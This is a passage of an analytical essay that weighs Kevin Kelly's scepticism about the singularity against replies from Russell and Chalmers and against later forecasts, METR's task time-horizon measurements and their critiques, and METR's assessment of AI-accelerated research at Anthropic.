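The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter sceptical of the case for AI risk, calls the five objections "pretty sensible". *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that all five could be true and superintelligence could still exist. It would only have to outperform people, not resemble them or be unlimited. The claim about general-purpose minds also seems weaker now. Kelly wrote that a "do everything" mind would always lose to specialists, but people use Claude, a general-purpose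 model, for both advanced mathematics and e-mails.

Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and he starts with animals. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Machines are already far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. He expects this to continue, as it has with industrial machines, which together beat people at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything.

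In the Princeton reply, the blogger accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but rejects Kelly's conclusion. A baseball centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, and every professional does all three far better than the blogger, so it makes sense to call the professionals better players. Likewise, one mind is smarter than another if it is ahead on every dimension, so no single scale is needed. A reader of the blog objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has such a list for intelligence.

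The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) answers Kelly without needing the list in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. A species can be better at one thing and still be at the mercy of a species that is better at the things that matter. This is the better reply because it works even if machines never overtake people at everything. But on both Kelly's view and the Princeton blogger's, if machines pass people in one ability after another, there is no single date when machines overtake people.

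Kelly argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Russell lists the point about infinity among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". The philosopher David Chalmers had already given a fuller answer in *The Singularity* (2010). He accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Kelly's own example of speed illustrates this, since light is more than 20 million times faster than the fastest sprinter. Anissimov adds that neurons fire a couple of hundred times a second, while computer chips perform billions of operations. Kelly himself also says that calculators beat humans at arithmetic, which they couldn't do if humans were at the maximum.

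Finite limits rule out what Chalmers calls the strict sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. But he uses the word for an intelligence explosion, which would still count as a singularity if it stopped at a thousand times human ability.

Kelly ends the article with the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose followers waited for decades after the Second World War for aircraft to return with more goods. Like his earlier comparison to the Rapture, this one relies on people's eagerness for something, which is no evidence about whether it will arrive. The islanders also were not building the aircraft they were waiting for, whereas AI researchers are trying to build the technology they expect.

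Kelly admits that he could be wrong, and puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero but very low. His list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. In 2006 he had called this a Type 3 mind and doubted whether humans have one. The 2017 article gives a reason why a machine might not manage it either. Inventing new kinds of mind takes experiments, data and trial and error as well as intelligence. Much depends on how long those experiments take. A researcher testing a new AI doesn't have to wait for cells to divide, but may have to wait weeks for a large model to finish training.

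## What forecasts and measurements of AI show

Kurzweil's forecast date for the singularity has stayed at 2045, which was 39 years away when Kelly published the essay and is 19 years away now. If the singularity moved along with the people waiting for it, as Kelly says, forecasts of it would slip by about a year every year. Kurzweil told Kelly in 2017 that he was still comfortable with 2029 as the date for machines comparable to the human neocortex. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

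A forecast date that doesn't change can still be wrong, as von Foerster's doomsday was, and a forecaster may keep the same date out of stubbornness. People who revise their dates as evidence comes in provide a better test.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, does this often, and its dates have moved in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which machines take over AI research during 2027. By November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was predicting human-level AI around 2030. In August 2026 he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group uses this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the likely date to 2027. Its simple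 extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Kelly could point to 2025, when the forecast date moved later at a rate of more than a year per year. But between August and November 2026 the date came about a year closer, which should not happen if the singularity is a mirage. The new date also needs some caution, because a superhuman AI researcher is only a step towards what Vinge and Kurzweil described. The forecasters say that their biggest single reason for the change was a report on Anthropic by the organisation METR, so the date's reliability depends heavily on that report.

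### Predicting within one's own lifetime

In 2007 Kelly suggested that the hope of living to see a technology, rather than any curve, could explain why people predict it will arrive soon. The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* begins with a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab. She had collected public predictions that people would be able to download their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope in predictions about other technologies.

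Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about technology will be for dates no later than this point.

Kelly's evidence was weak. Maes had not kept her data. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and in half of them the predictor expected to see it if they lived to 100. A forty-year-old would then have sixty years left, so many forecasts would meet this condition whatever the motive behind them. Kelly also gave 2040 as both the average predicted date and the point for the baby boomers, but with the 80-year lifespan he assumed, someone born in 1950 dies in 2030.

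AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a better test, using predictions of human-level AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). If people predict that AI will arrive just before they die, older people should predict a much shorter wait. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, so age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation.

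AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, because these could save a person from death and human-level AI by itself might not. The result also doesn't rule out a predicted date that keeps receding. If people of every age always answered "twenty years from now", most would expect to live to see it, but their answers wouldn't correlate with age. Hope is a poor explanation for the newest forecasts, though. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, because they think nobody is on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

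### "Zero evidence" of exponential progress

In his 2017 article, Kelly wrote that there was "zero evidence" that artificial intelligence was increasing exponentially by any measure. He argued that only the inputs were growing exponentially, and that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has since produced the best-known candidate for such a measure, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

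METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI then attempts each task six times. If p is its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, METR fits the curve

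log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where α reflects the AI's ability and β how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

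METR has published three main estimates of how fast the horizon doubles:

- In March 2025 it gave about seven months, for models released since 2019. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.
- In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, it gave 4.3 months for the period since 2023. This version has 228 tasks.
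- In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave 3.6 months, after adding tasks that they estimate would take people far longer still.

If a model has a horizon of one hour, its successors need log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 32 months if it doubles every 4.3 months, and 27 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

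The falling estimates look like the shrinking doubling time of hyperbolic growth, but they cover different periods and tasks, and the later ones leave out the slow early years. When METR fitted several curves to the models of 2019 to early 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of a speed-up in three out of four measures, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This could be a one-time increase in pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward uses a sizeable share of computing power and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure does not yet show this slowdown.

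Kelly may have been right about the evidence in 2017, since METR's series starts with models from 2019, but his claim is now wrong for at least one useful measure. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had one of about twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The measurement for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the ends of that range imply doubling times of 5.5 and 3.5 months, both far shorter than three years.

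An AI with twice the horizon may not be "twice as smart". *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a scale on which one extra unit of AI capability always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. For example, in METR's formula, if ability (α) rises by the same amount each month, the horizon, 2^(α/β), grows exponentially. Kurzweil made a similar point to Kelly in 2017, when he said that AI advances by levels and that each extra level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Kelly took this as a concession, but steady gains in ability can still double the length of task that an AI can do.

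### Tidy tasks and real work

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a model that gets slightly better can advance quickly through that range. Going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method did.

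They do not dispute the exponential growth. Overall, the straight-line assumption was close enough that METR's chart nearly matches their own estimates of ability. Extending it to longer tasks is a problem because the tasks they studied go up to about thirty hours, and longer ones might be unusually easy or hard for their length. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, so the working month in the example above was well outside the reliable range.

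The human times are uncertain too. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the attempts on which people had failed, the horizons rose by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that shortens every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task would matter more. For example, METR might have assigned better engineers to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

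A bigger worry is that the tasks are tidy. METR's contractors start without the background knowledge that employees have, and a program can check the result. Developers can also train AI most easily on such work. In November METR added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

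In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how long a task their models can complete for their own staff. He used the horizon for 80% success, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, he puts the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make the horizon on OpenAI's real work about twelve minutes.

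Some of this gap may come from the comparison, because Naam extrapolated his long horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from METR measurements. He also discusses the objection that some tasks employees assign may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could barely reach 80% success. Shorter horizons are also compatible with exponential growth, since METR found similar growth in other fields from very different starting points. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time to judge by, but if the slower growth continues, the rapid doubling will turn out to apply to tidy tasks and not to work in general.

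### Whether people can start the chain

Kelly's doubt that people can start a chain of ever smarter minds came with a classification in the 2006 essay:

- A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but can't reproduce its own.
- A Type 2 mind can make artificial minds, but none much smarter than itself.
- A Type 3 mind can make one smart enough to make a still smarter one.

Kelly wrote that people assume they have Type 3 minds, but that they might have Type 1 minds, and that greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly.

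Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees fall just short because they lack the abilities needed to create technology. He thought a few small genetic changes separated humans from their primate ancestors, including changes that produced a larger cortex and a thumb suited to handling tools. A chimpanzee's thumb pivots in the wrong place for this. Humans were already looking inside the brain and simulating what they found, and he expected them to work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years.

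Those twenty years ended in 2026, and neuroscientists are nowhere near finished. AI has advanced anyway, because developers train large networks on data instead of copying the brain region by region. This weakens both Kurzweil's argument and Kelly's. Kelly's types of mind suggest that a mind must understand a greater mind to design it. Training produces much of the design by trial and error, so developers can build a system they don't fully understand. This process is closer to the evolution Kelly allowed for, but much faster.

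METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on whether machines now help to build better machines. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

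Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration accounts for half of current progress, and 80% of it would be 40% of the total.

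Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted material could be read in several ways. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration.

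Even if METR is right, a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining chain, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next one enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's calculation shows how demanding this is. It assumes that progress used to come equally from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, because output grows only with the square root of labour. Cotra estimates that it now takes about ten times the labour, since some months of faster progress have used up easier ideas, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

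So a tenfold gain in labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress, much as Kelly's argument about thinkism would suggest. The gain in labour must also keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks it may grow fast enough, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. A single faster year is equally consistent with the start of a chain and a one-off step to a higher speed.

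People also still do part of the work. Anthropic's researchers work alongside the models, and METR's tests suggest that models remain weak at some research skills, such as designing a useful evaluation. If Lifland and colleagues are right, machines will be able to do the research without people sometime in 2027, which will allow a much more direct test of Kelly's doubt about Type 3 minds.
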